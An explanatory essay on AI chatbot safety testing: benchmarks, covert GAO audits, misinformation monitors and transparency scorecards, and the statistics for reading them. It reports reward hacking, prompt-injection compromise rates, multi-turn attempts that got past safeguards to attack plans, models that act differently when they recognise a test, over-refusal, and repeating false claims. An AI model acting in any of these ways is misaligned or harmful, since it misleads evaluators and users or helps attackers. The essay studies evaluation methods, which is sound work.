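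Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with 17 benchmarks. Much of it concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, so it bears less directly on what a chatbot tells a user. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 percent of the time. In another benchmark, attackers hide instructions in the material a model is processing. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the best result, with attackers compromising it 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Combining these results into a single grade for Google would hide how much they vary by model and benchmark.

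Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it grades. That arrangement is awkward, but it evidently didn't lead to lenient grading on hidden instructions, where an Nvidia model came last, at 94.3 percent.

### What a refusal is worth

CCDH concluded from Claude's result that the technology to prevent this kind of harm exists and that other companies lack the will to use it. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), of McGill University in Canada, reached a similar view from their own tests in *Online Harms AI Audit*, calling the gap between chatbots a fixable design choice. One chatbot that reliably refuses proves that refusing is possible, but not that it can be done without making a chatbot less useful. A useless chatbot that turned down every request would get a perfect score on violence.

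In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In a test for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies warned that such stress tests may not reflect real use. Anthropic added that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks using external tools.

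Steel and colleagues measured only harmful replies. They argue that developers already lose users to rivals when a chatbot is overcautious, but rarely lose a customer when it harms someone. That is a reasonable argument for testing harm first, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots with the same harm score would still want to know which one refuses to discuss overdoses with a nurse.

### Who judges an answer

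ADL used both people and AI models to grade the replies. However accurate the grading was, it relied on ADL's definitions, which not everyone shares. One of the index's three subject areas is bias against Zionists and Zionism, and people disagree sharply about when criticism of Zionism is antisemitic. For readers who draw that line differently from ADL, the separate results for each area are more useful than the overall score.

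Few groups can afford to have people read 25,000 chats, so AI graders are now common. Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce AI Research and colleagues used one in a 2025 study, described in Lrytas' *Tyrimo rezultatai* (2025), a Lithuanian article drawn from New Scientist. They adapted a language model to follow the judgments of two people on more than 100 similar questions, then had it grade AI search tools' answers to 303 questions on eight measures. By the model's count, 47 percent of GPT-4.5's claims lacked support, as did 97.5 percent of those from one Perplexity research tool. Aleksandra Urman of the University of Zurich objected that the results depended heavily on the AI grader, and doubted that people had checked it well enough. She also called the researchers' test of agreement, a Pearson correlation, very non-standard.

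Her second objection matters because a correlation measures only whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. If a person gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and the AI gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same answer the same mark. Every answer would look better than the person judged it to be, and the published rate of bad answers would be wrong.

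Even a fairly accurate AI grader can distort a low rate. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the grader catches 90 percent of the unsafe replies but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.6 percent, almost six times the true rate. If 10 percent of a second chatbot's replies are unsafe, its measured rate will be 18 percent, so it will look only about 1.5 times as bad as the first when its true rate is five times as high. An evaluator can estimate these errors by having people grade a random sample of the replies, including those the AI passed as safe.

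### How many replies a ranking needs

Chance can produce a ranking from two chatbots that are equally safe. Suppose a tester puts 60 questions to each of two chatbots and gets 30 unsafe answers from the first and 24 from the second. The rates are 50 and 40 percent, a gap of 10 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.4 × 0.6/60) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about −8 to +28 points. The first chatbot could be much worse than the second or somewhat better, so the test can't be used to rank them. With about 190 questions for each chatbot, the interval around the same gap would just exclude zero. A tester would need nearly 400 questions for each chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

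The problem gets worse when more chatbots are ranked. Ten chatbots form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe, a tester who compared every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold would expect to find about two false differences, and news reports could feature either one.

Chance affects some results of the 2026 tests more than others. CCDH used only 18 scenarios, but its gap between Claude and Perplexity is too wide to be luck, while the three-point gap between Perplexity and Meta AI means very little. ADL held roughly 4,200 chats with each model, so chance should matter little, but the one-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini could easily depend on how ADL weighted each type of question. FAR.AI found no reusable attack on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 randomly assembled attempts. By a standard rule (3 divided by the number of attempts), the true success rate for such attacks is probably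 below 0.3 percent. That estimate applies only to attacks like those FAR.AI tried, which excluded more complex and expensive ones, and FAR.AI warns that its result doesn't certify either model as secure.

Repeating a test question adds less information than asking a new one. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, so one failure in a single pass would give a failure rate of 4 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent must therefore come from several passes. The extra passes show how consistently the model behaves in those 25 scenarios, but not how it would behave in others.

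### What the app adds

Two studies discussed earlier found that a chatbot can behave better or worse through its API than in its app. The McGill researchers tried to measure how much protection the app adds. They ran 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the website, and Meta AI only through its website. The attacks sought six kinds of harmful content named in a Canadian online-safety bill, and 145 of them (35 percent) got the chatbot to produce the content in full.

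Results varied widely around the average. Attacks through the API succeeded 2 percent of the time against Anthropic's Haiku model and 62 percent of the time against both ChatGPT and Gemini. On the websites, the rate was 5 percent for Meta AI, 38 percent for ChatGPT and 67 percent for Gemini. Meta AI did well because a filter blocked most requests before the model could answer them. Attacks on one Gemini model succeeded more often in English (77 percent) than in French (47 percent).

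ChatGPT's website looked 24 points safer than its API. If each of the seven systems had 60 runs, as the totals suggest, the 95 percent interval for that gap is about 6 to 41 points, so there is probably a real difference. Gemini's website did 5 points worse than its API, but the interval runs from 12 points better to 22 points worse, which is no evidence of a difference. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the runs shared a theme.

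But the researchers can't say that OpenAI's filters made ChatGPT's website safer. They had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, whereas the website mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. The filters, the difference in models, or both could explain the gap. The website's 38 percent result may be all a parent needs to know, but a regulator who wants to know whether the filters work also needs to know the cause. So does anyone who compares scores over time, because a developer can change a chatbot's score by sending its users to another model.

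Steel and colleagues conclude that voluntary measures are insufficient, and they support the bill. Their results show how uneven those measures are, but tests of this kind cannot show whether legislation would even them out.

### A government test in secret

Congress funds the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit the US government. In spring 2026, the GAO tested four chatbots without their developers' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI, and she now plans hearings on the findings. The GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose the four most popular American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk (2026), it randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Homeland Security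 Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

The investigators posed as ordinary users who knew little about AI. According to Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun* (2026), an Albanian news report, the questions they had written in advance produced nothing harmful, but the investigators obtained increasingly specific material as the conversations went on. Despite some resistance from all four platforms, they got information for an attack plan from each in less than 12 hours, including targets and methods.

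The investigators checked the plans through research, talks with experts and visits to the sites, and called them "largely viable." The news agency AP (2026) reported that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target. A proposed date didn't match the event it was supposed to coincide with, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and left some instructions untested, and nobody carried out the plans, so "largely viable" is an informed judgment.

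GAO published the report on November 18. It labeled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan, and it withheld the prompts.

GAO ran one test per platform. A single success is enough to show that somebody could obtain usable attack information from a chatbot, but four tests are almost worthless for estimating how often that would happen. Suppose every platform had the same chance p of yielding a plan in a test like this. The chance of four successes out of four is p⁴, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is above about 47 percent. GAO's four successes are therefore compatible with safeguards that would have held in half of such attempts.

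Anthropic made a version of this point, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured only one moment, and that they did not support comparisons between platforms. Random assignment did not make the platforms comparable, because a platform tested on the bombing was never tested on the grid. Press reports that all four chatbots failed were accurate, but the tests gave no basis for saying which did best.

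Differences between the tests help explain why FAR.AI's leaderboard seems to contradict GAO's results. FAR.AI tested newer models and looked for a reusable attack that would work across most of a subject area. It found none for Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. GAO's investigators got a plan from all four platforms, but they needed only one plan and had hours of conversation to get it.

### How the companies answered GAO

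According to AP, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings. OpenAI argued that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators or other sources. The objection was fair, because the investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its description of the methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

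One company also counted the results differently. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, told FedScoop about discussing more than 300 of the investigators' prompts with the company (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). He said it classed a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections toward something safer. Walsh said this was almost showing off the safeguards, but that his team had still got what it was after.

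Both sides can be right. If a chatbot gives way to one dangerous request in 100, and the requests are independent, the chance that it gives way at least once in 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The company can therefore correctly report a 99 percent success rate even though a persistent attacker will almost always get a dangerous answer. Real requests aren't independent, since a persistent user learns from each refusal, which probably raises the attacker's chances further. For a hazard where one bad answer is enough, the more useful figure is the share of attempts that succeed, counting a whole series of requests as one attempt. A count of individual replies would suit a fault such as flattery, which does its harm by repetition.

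All four companies said that their products had improved since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, 2026). That was true, as it would be of almost any careful test. At least five months passed between GAO's spring tests and its report, and ADL and CCDH both took about three months or more. GAO had to consult experts, visit sites and invite the companies to comment, and the companies had moved on to newer models by the time it finished.

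To support its claim, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. It also said that three of the earlier responses had fallen short of its policies and that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside the company verified any of this. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because GAO's investigators chose each new question based on the last answer, while a replay doesn't adapt to the new model's refusals. The replay makes it plausible that OpenAI fixed those particular failures, but showing that ChatGPT had become harder to misuse would require a new test by outsiders.

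SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, objected on other grounds, saying that it does not moderate all accounts the same way and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, a tester with a free account might have met stricter safeguards. It would also mean that someone planning an attack could get looser safeguards by paying for an account.

Because the auditors tested covertly, they could see how the companies reacted to suspicious users, which a test arranged with the developers could not have shown. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error, according to IBTimes UK.

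### What a web search would have found

Anthropic's strongest objection was that GAO had no baseline. Some of what a chatbot tells a would-be attacker is already on the internet, so a test that records only the chatbot's answers can't measure what researchers call uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the tool. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. CCDH's published figures likewise count helpful replies but don't measure how much the help added, and FAR.AI says its leaderboard doesn't show how useful the answers would be to a real attacker.

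In such a comparison, one group of volunteers gets a task and a search engine, and a second group gets the same task, the search engine and a chatbot. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the chatbot. Suppose each group has 20 people, and the experts find 6 workable plans in the first and 9 in the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 percent interval runs from about −15 to +45. The evaluator would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true uplift of that size. Rather than ask that many people to plan a bombing, evaluators can set a harmless task that needs similar skills, but they then have to argue that it is similar enough.

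The missing baseline weakens GAO's findings about danger more than its findings about control. FedScoop reported that Walsh took the results as a sign that the companies don't fully control their own products. That conclusion holds even if every fact in the plans was on the web, because the platforms had tried to withhold the information and failed. Hassan claimed that a terrorist can get a concrete playbook from an AI platform, but how much danger that adds depends largely on whether the same terrorist could have put one together in a library.

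A baseline also depends on the user. An engineer may gain little from a chatbot that summarizes public documents, while a 13-year-old might not have found or understood them. GAO noted that the time needed to get a plan could vary with the user's experience.

### Results without recipes

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. GAO could not do so without teaching readers how to get past the safeguards, so outsiders have to take its results largely on trust, including the judgment that the plans would work.

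Developers face the same difficulty if they don't have the prompts. OpenAI evidently had them, since it replayed them. Anthropic asked GAO in October for more detail, hoping to repeat the tests and perhaps improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. FAR.AI, which has a more settled procedure, gave every company the full findings confidentially before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses, then removed operational detail from the public version.

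Sharing every prompt has a drawback, though, since the developer can train its model on those prompts alone. An evaluator could avoid this by giving the developer half of its conversations and keeping the other half for the next test. It could also have a second evaluator, bound to secrecy, rerun some of the conversations and publish only whether the results agreed. The conflict hardly arises for most other subjects. A tester who asks about fever medicine or antisemitic myths can usually print every question, and readers have less reason to excuse one who doesn't.

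## Whether products improved after a published test

Outsiders must test again to check the improvements that companies claimed after GAO's tests. The best-known retest was done before ChatGPT existed, on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

### Gender Shades

In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They tested each product on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 21 to 35 percent.

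Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their disclosure procedure from computer security, where a researcher who finds a weakness tells the manufacturer privately, gives it time to respond, and then publishes. They sent their results to the three companies first and later named the companies publicly.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the benchmark again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Their overall error rates had fallen by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified darker-skinned women 31.37 percent of the time and Kairos's 22.50 percent, roughly the same as the three named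 companies' rates before the audit.

We would expect this pattern if naming companies worked, but the comparison isn't controlled because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the start. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 percent in 2017, it would have fallen by nearly 19 points without any audit naming the company, a larger drop than at one of the three named companies.

The retest also used the same photographs as the first audit. A company that knew its product did badly on them could collect similar pictures for training. A product that got better at formal portraits of politicians may have improved less on the photos its customers send. Still, all three products improved sharply on the publicized fault within months, and coincidence isn't a very convincing explanation. The audit probably made a difference, but the study can't measure how much.

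### False claims in the news

Retests of chatbots have given less encouraging results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested leading chatbots since July 2024. Its standard test uses ten false claims circulating online. NewsGuard asks each chatbot about each claim in three ways, for a total of 30 replies: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. The table combines figures from two NewsGuard reports, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), with June 2025 figures from Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*.

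| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Whether chatbots improved over the year to August 2025 depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard's headline was that false answers had nearly doubled. But if refusals count as failures, as they did in NewsGuard's earlier monthly reports, the failure rate fell from 49 percent to 35 percent. Developers had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), so users got more correct answers and also more false ones. Of the questions they answered, chatbots got 26 percent wrong in 2024 and 35 percent wrong in 2025. If the questions they used to decline were about as hard as the rest, roughly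 half of the increase in false answers came from answering more questions and half from answering less accurately.

Some of the change may be due to chance. NewsGuard tests current claims, so each round uses different ones, and some are harder than others. If the rate for a single claim typically lies 20 points above or below the average, a round of ten claims has a standard error of about 6 points (20/√10), and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 9. The choice of claims could only just produce a rise of 17 points over a year. The 15-point jump between July and August 2025 suggests that swings of this size do happen. The disappearance of refusals is much too large and steady to be due to chance.

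For the first year, NewsGuard published only averages, hoping that the companies would cooperate. It first named the chatbots in September 2025, explaining that the stakes had grown too high (NewsGuard, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that Claude had repeated false claims in 10 percent of its answers, Gemini in 17 percent, ChatGPT in 40 percent and Perplexity in 47 percent. Each chatbot gave 30 replies, so the gap between Claude and Gemini was only two replies. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, according to The Decoder, and a decline that large is hard to attribute to the choice of claims. Dataconomy reported that the rate for Mistral's Le Chat was 37 percent in both years.

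If naming the chatbots had put pressure on their developers, the rate should have fallen in later rounds. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28 percent, about 7 points lower than in August. That drop was less than half the size of the earlier one-month jump, and NewsGuard had meanwhile gone from testing ten chatbots to testing eleven. It tested the same eleven again in May, but its announcement, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no rate. Readers have to fill in a form to download the report, which probably makes ordinary users less likely to see the results.

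Claude came first in all seven audits that NewsGuard published between March 2025 and February 2026, but it did less well in a special test in April 2026. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported that the free version repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 replies to ordinary users and 2 of 10 replies to users posing as propagandists. The combined rate was 17 percent (5 of 30), up from 7 percent (3 of 45) in a May 2025 audit of Russian claims, but the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 25. Claude may well have become worse, as NewsGuard concluded, but these figures can't establish it. Anthropic asked about the method but had not answered NewsGuard's questions when the article appeared, four days after the first inquiry.

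NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because AI developers can use its data to train their models and build safeguards. Poor results for chatbots help advertise that data. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### News answers graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found some improvement between two rounds of tests. In December 2024 BBC researchers put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists graded the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. The BBC published the results in February 2025. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a larger round in May and June, in which the BBC joined broadcasters from 18 countries.

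In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with at least one significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 answers in the first round to 37 percent of 237 in the second. The 95 percent interval for the drop is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Across all countries, the second-round share was 45 percent, which is not comparable with the first round because that round covered only the BBC.

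Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46 percent to 25, but ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27 percent to 10, while Gemini's stayed at about 47 percent. Overall, the rate of accuracy problems fell only from 31 percent to 25, which could be due to chance.

The researchers had also switched from the paid to the free versions of some products, to match what most people use. If free versions are generally worse, the products improved more than measured. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, so its better sourcing may have come from changes to its search feature.

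It is hard to credit the BBC's report with any of this improvement. It came out two months into the five or six months between the rounds, and the developers were improving their search tools anyway. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources, which few real users would type. A third round could show whether the improvement lasted, and the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to an EBU (2025) press release.

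### ChatGPT and vulnerable teenagers

On August 6, 2025, CCDH published a test in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Vilcarino (2025) reported that more than half of 1,200 replies were harmful. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, and CCDH then sent 120 prompts on the same subjects to both GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* (Quinn) reports that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 replies (53 percent) and GPT-4o in 52 (43 percent). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to keep talking in 99 percent of its replies, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o.

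The last difference is very large and almost certainly real, but the difference in harmful content is much less certain. If the two sets of replies are independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 3 points in GPT-5's favor to 22 points against it. CCDH had also tested GPT-4o in August, when its rate of harmful content was over 50 percent, so its score differed between the two tests by nearly as much as the two models differed in the retest.

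Since GPT-5 came out a day after the first report, the retest can't show how OpenAI responded to it. A later update might show this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model led to 65 to 80 percent fewer inadequate replies in conversations about mental distress. But OpenAI had already announced work on this problem when it launched GPT-5, and the parents of a teenager who died had since sued the company. CCDH's complaints seem to have had little direct effect. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says the company answered one of 20 reports of harmful content.

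OpenAI also compared the August and October models on new sets of test questions. On threatening harassment, for example, the score rose from 0.653 to 0.706, while on extremism it fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI built these sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favors any new model. If two models each failed on a different 10 percent of all questions, they would be equally good, but the new one would look nearly perfect on a test made up only of the old one's failures. An outside retest of the October model would avoid this bias if its questions were chosen before anyone had seen either model's replies.

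### Better scores without safer products

A developer can improve its score by fixing only its answers to the test questions. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, while the AI summaries in Microsoft's Bing usually failed to. NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, and they no longer produce an AI summary. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. But nobody has shown that Bing now handles other false stories better.

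A score can improve in this way without anyone trying to cheat. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots may do much better on a false claim once articles debunking it enter their training data. NewsGuard publishes such articles, so its work may improve chatbots' answers about the claims it tests but not about new ones. Even the answers about tested claims may not improve. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had published fact checks on the subjects. In May 2026, NewsGuard explained that a French magazine had never published a report saying thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. In July, Meta AI still attributed the story to the magazine and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

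Evaluators who reuse their questions, as Raji and Buolamwini did, can easily compare two rounds, but companies can prepare for the second. Writing new questions each time, as NewsGuard does, prevents this, but the score may then change only because the new questions are easier.

Developers can also choose which version of a model gets a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The votes measure preference, but the same selection could distort any safety ranking that lets developers submit their own entries. If 27 versions were equally safe and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 6 points too high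 on average, by luck alone. Such selection is much less of a problem when the tester uses the public app, as NewsGuard and the broadcasters do.

Another possibility is that the score mostly measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, used common benchmarks to score the general ability of a large number of models, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore do better on those safety benchmarks just by training a larger model, and claim progress on safety. Where the test measures something like the accuracy of news answers, users still benefit from the higher score, but it would probably have risen without the test. For faults that don't shrink as models become more capable, a better average can be misleading, since a more capable model may also give more useful help to someone planning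 harm.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Suppose Fennel, the invented chatbot from the fever-medicine example, gives bad advice in 5 percent of replies when it recognizes a test and in 20 percent otherwise. If it recognizes 30 percent of the test conversations, its measured rate of bad advice will be 15.5 percent. If a new version recognizes 80 percent of them, the measured rate will fall to 8 percent, but parents asking about real children will still get bad advice 20 percent of the time. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by using ordinary accounts and questions taken from real conversations. The broadcasters took their common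 questions from their audiences, but adding a request for the broadcaster's own sources may have made those questions easier to recognize as a test.

### A study that could settle the question

Public tests cover nearly all the leading chatbots, and the obscure ones that remain may develop differently, so untested chatbots may not show what would have happened without publication. An evaluator can instead take a single chatbot and compare the faults that public tests covered with those they did not, much as crash tests of the driver's side made the passenger side a useful comparison.

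Suppose an evaluator tests ten chatbots for nine faults each, such as wrong doses, flattery and false news stories. For each chatbot, it randomly picks three faults to publish with the company's name, three to report to the company privately, and three to keep to itself until the study ends. A few months later it tests everything again. If a new model makes a chatbot better at everything, all three groups of faults become less common, and the evaluator doesn't mistake this for an effect of publication. If the published faults decline more than the privately reported ones, publicity had an effect beyond that of informing the company. Raji and Buolamwini couldn't separate these effects because the companies in Gender Shades received both the results and the publicity.

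The study would have 30 faults in each group. If changes in individual faults typically differ from the average by 15 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 11 points. It could easily miss a smaller one. It would also understate the effect if a company that read about three faults went looking for others. And an evaluator shouldn't withhold a fault that could kill someone, so the study would have to use milder ones, which companies may be less eager to fix.

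The evaluator should publish only a random half of its questions, say 200 of 400 for each fault, and use all of them in the retest. If the rate of bad replies fell by 20 percentage points on the published questions and by 6 on the unpublished ones, most of the improvement on the published questions would come from preparing for the test. Graders shouldn't know which round a reply comes from.

One test before publication and one after would not be enough to show whether a chatbot improved, because chatbots change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several chatbots correctly said on some days that England had last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but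 said 2022 on other days. Several weeks of measurements before publication would show how much a score varies on its own and whether it was already improving. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year that could provide such a record, but because it has published its questions, it would also need some hidden ones.

NewsGuard could have run a small experiment on the effect of naming chatbots. By September 2025 it had a year of results for individual chatbots and had named none of them. It could have named five of the ten at random, kept the others anonymous for another six months, and compared the two groups' results. With only five chatbots in each group, the experiment would have detected only a large effect.

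## Scorecards of company practice

A company can document its safety testing much faster than it can make a chatbot safer, so public pressure should affect what developers disclose before it affects their products. Two scorecards have run long enough to check this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about the large models behind their products. The AI Safety Index, from a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute, has experts grade companies' safety practices.

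### A hundred questions

The transparency index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use. For most indicators, a company gets the point for answering the question, whatever the answer is. One question is whether the company tested the model's risks before release and published the results, and another is how much clean water it used to build the model.

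For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the web for information about ten companies, scored them and let them contest the scores. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators but relied on reports written by the companies themselves. Of the 19 companies contacted, 14 submitted reports, and the average rose to 58.

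*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell to about 41. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers separately decided whether each company had earned each point. They agreed 89.4 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond to their scores. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points.

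One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and the index left it out that year. Anthropic and Mistral didn't submit reports either, but the researchers scored them anyway. A ranking can't put much pressure on a company that can get off it by declining to take part.

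### Why scores rose in 2024

The eight companies scored in both editions gained 19 points on average in 2024, so the overall rise of 21 points was not just a result of scoring different companies. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of the remaining gain may come from public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

Much of the new information took little effort to provide. Several companies, for example, clarified that they had not used human labor to create training data. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 points to 75, although the index assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Its customers could now find out much more about the model, but the higher score is not evidence that the model had become safer.

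It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the first set of grades. Bommasani and colleagues compare their work to Raji and Buolamwini's retest of facial analysis products, in which newly tested companies did about as badly as the named companies had done at first. In the transparency index, by contrast, IBM, Writer and Mistral, first scored in 2024, got 64, 56 and 55 points, close to the overall average of 58. So companies may have disclosed more mainly because someone asked them for a report. But the newcomers had volunteered, and they could have read the first edition before writing their reports.

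There is better evidence that the index changed what some companies publish. Companies developed internal processes to prepare their reports. The 2025 edition found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had made commitments to the US government on this subject had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures about this because of the index.

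### Why scores fell in 2025

The table shows the nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
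| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

These nine companies averaged 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six. The overall average fell by 17, so about two-thirds of that fall came from a change in which companies the index scored. The four companies new to the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but those figures don't fit its published average.)

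The researchers had also changed the questions. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, while 36 were derived from old ones and 55 were new. Some of the revised indicators are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by saying that its language model generates text. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

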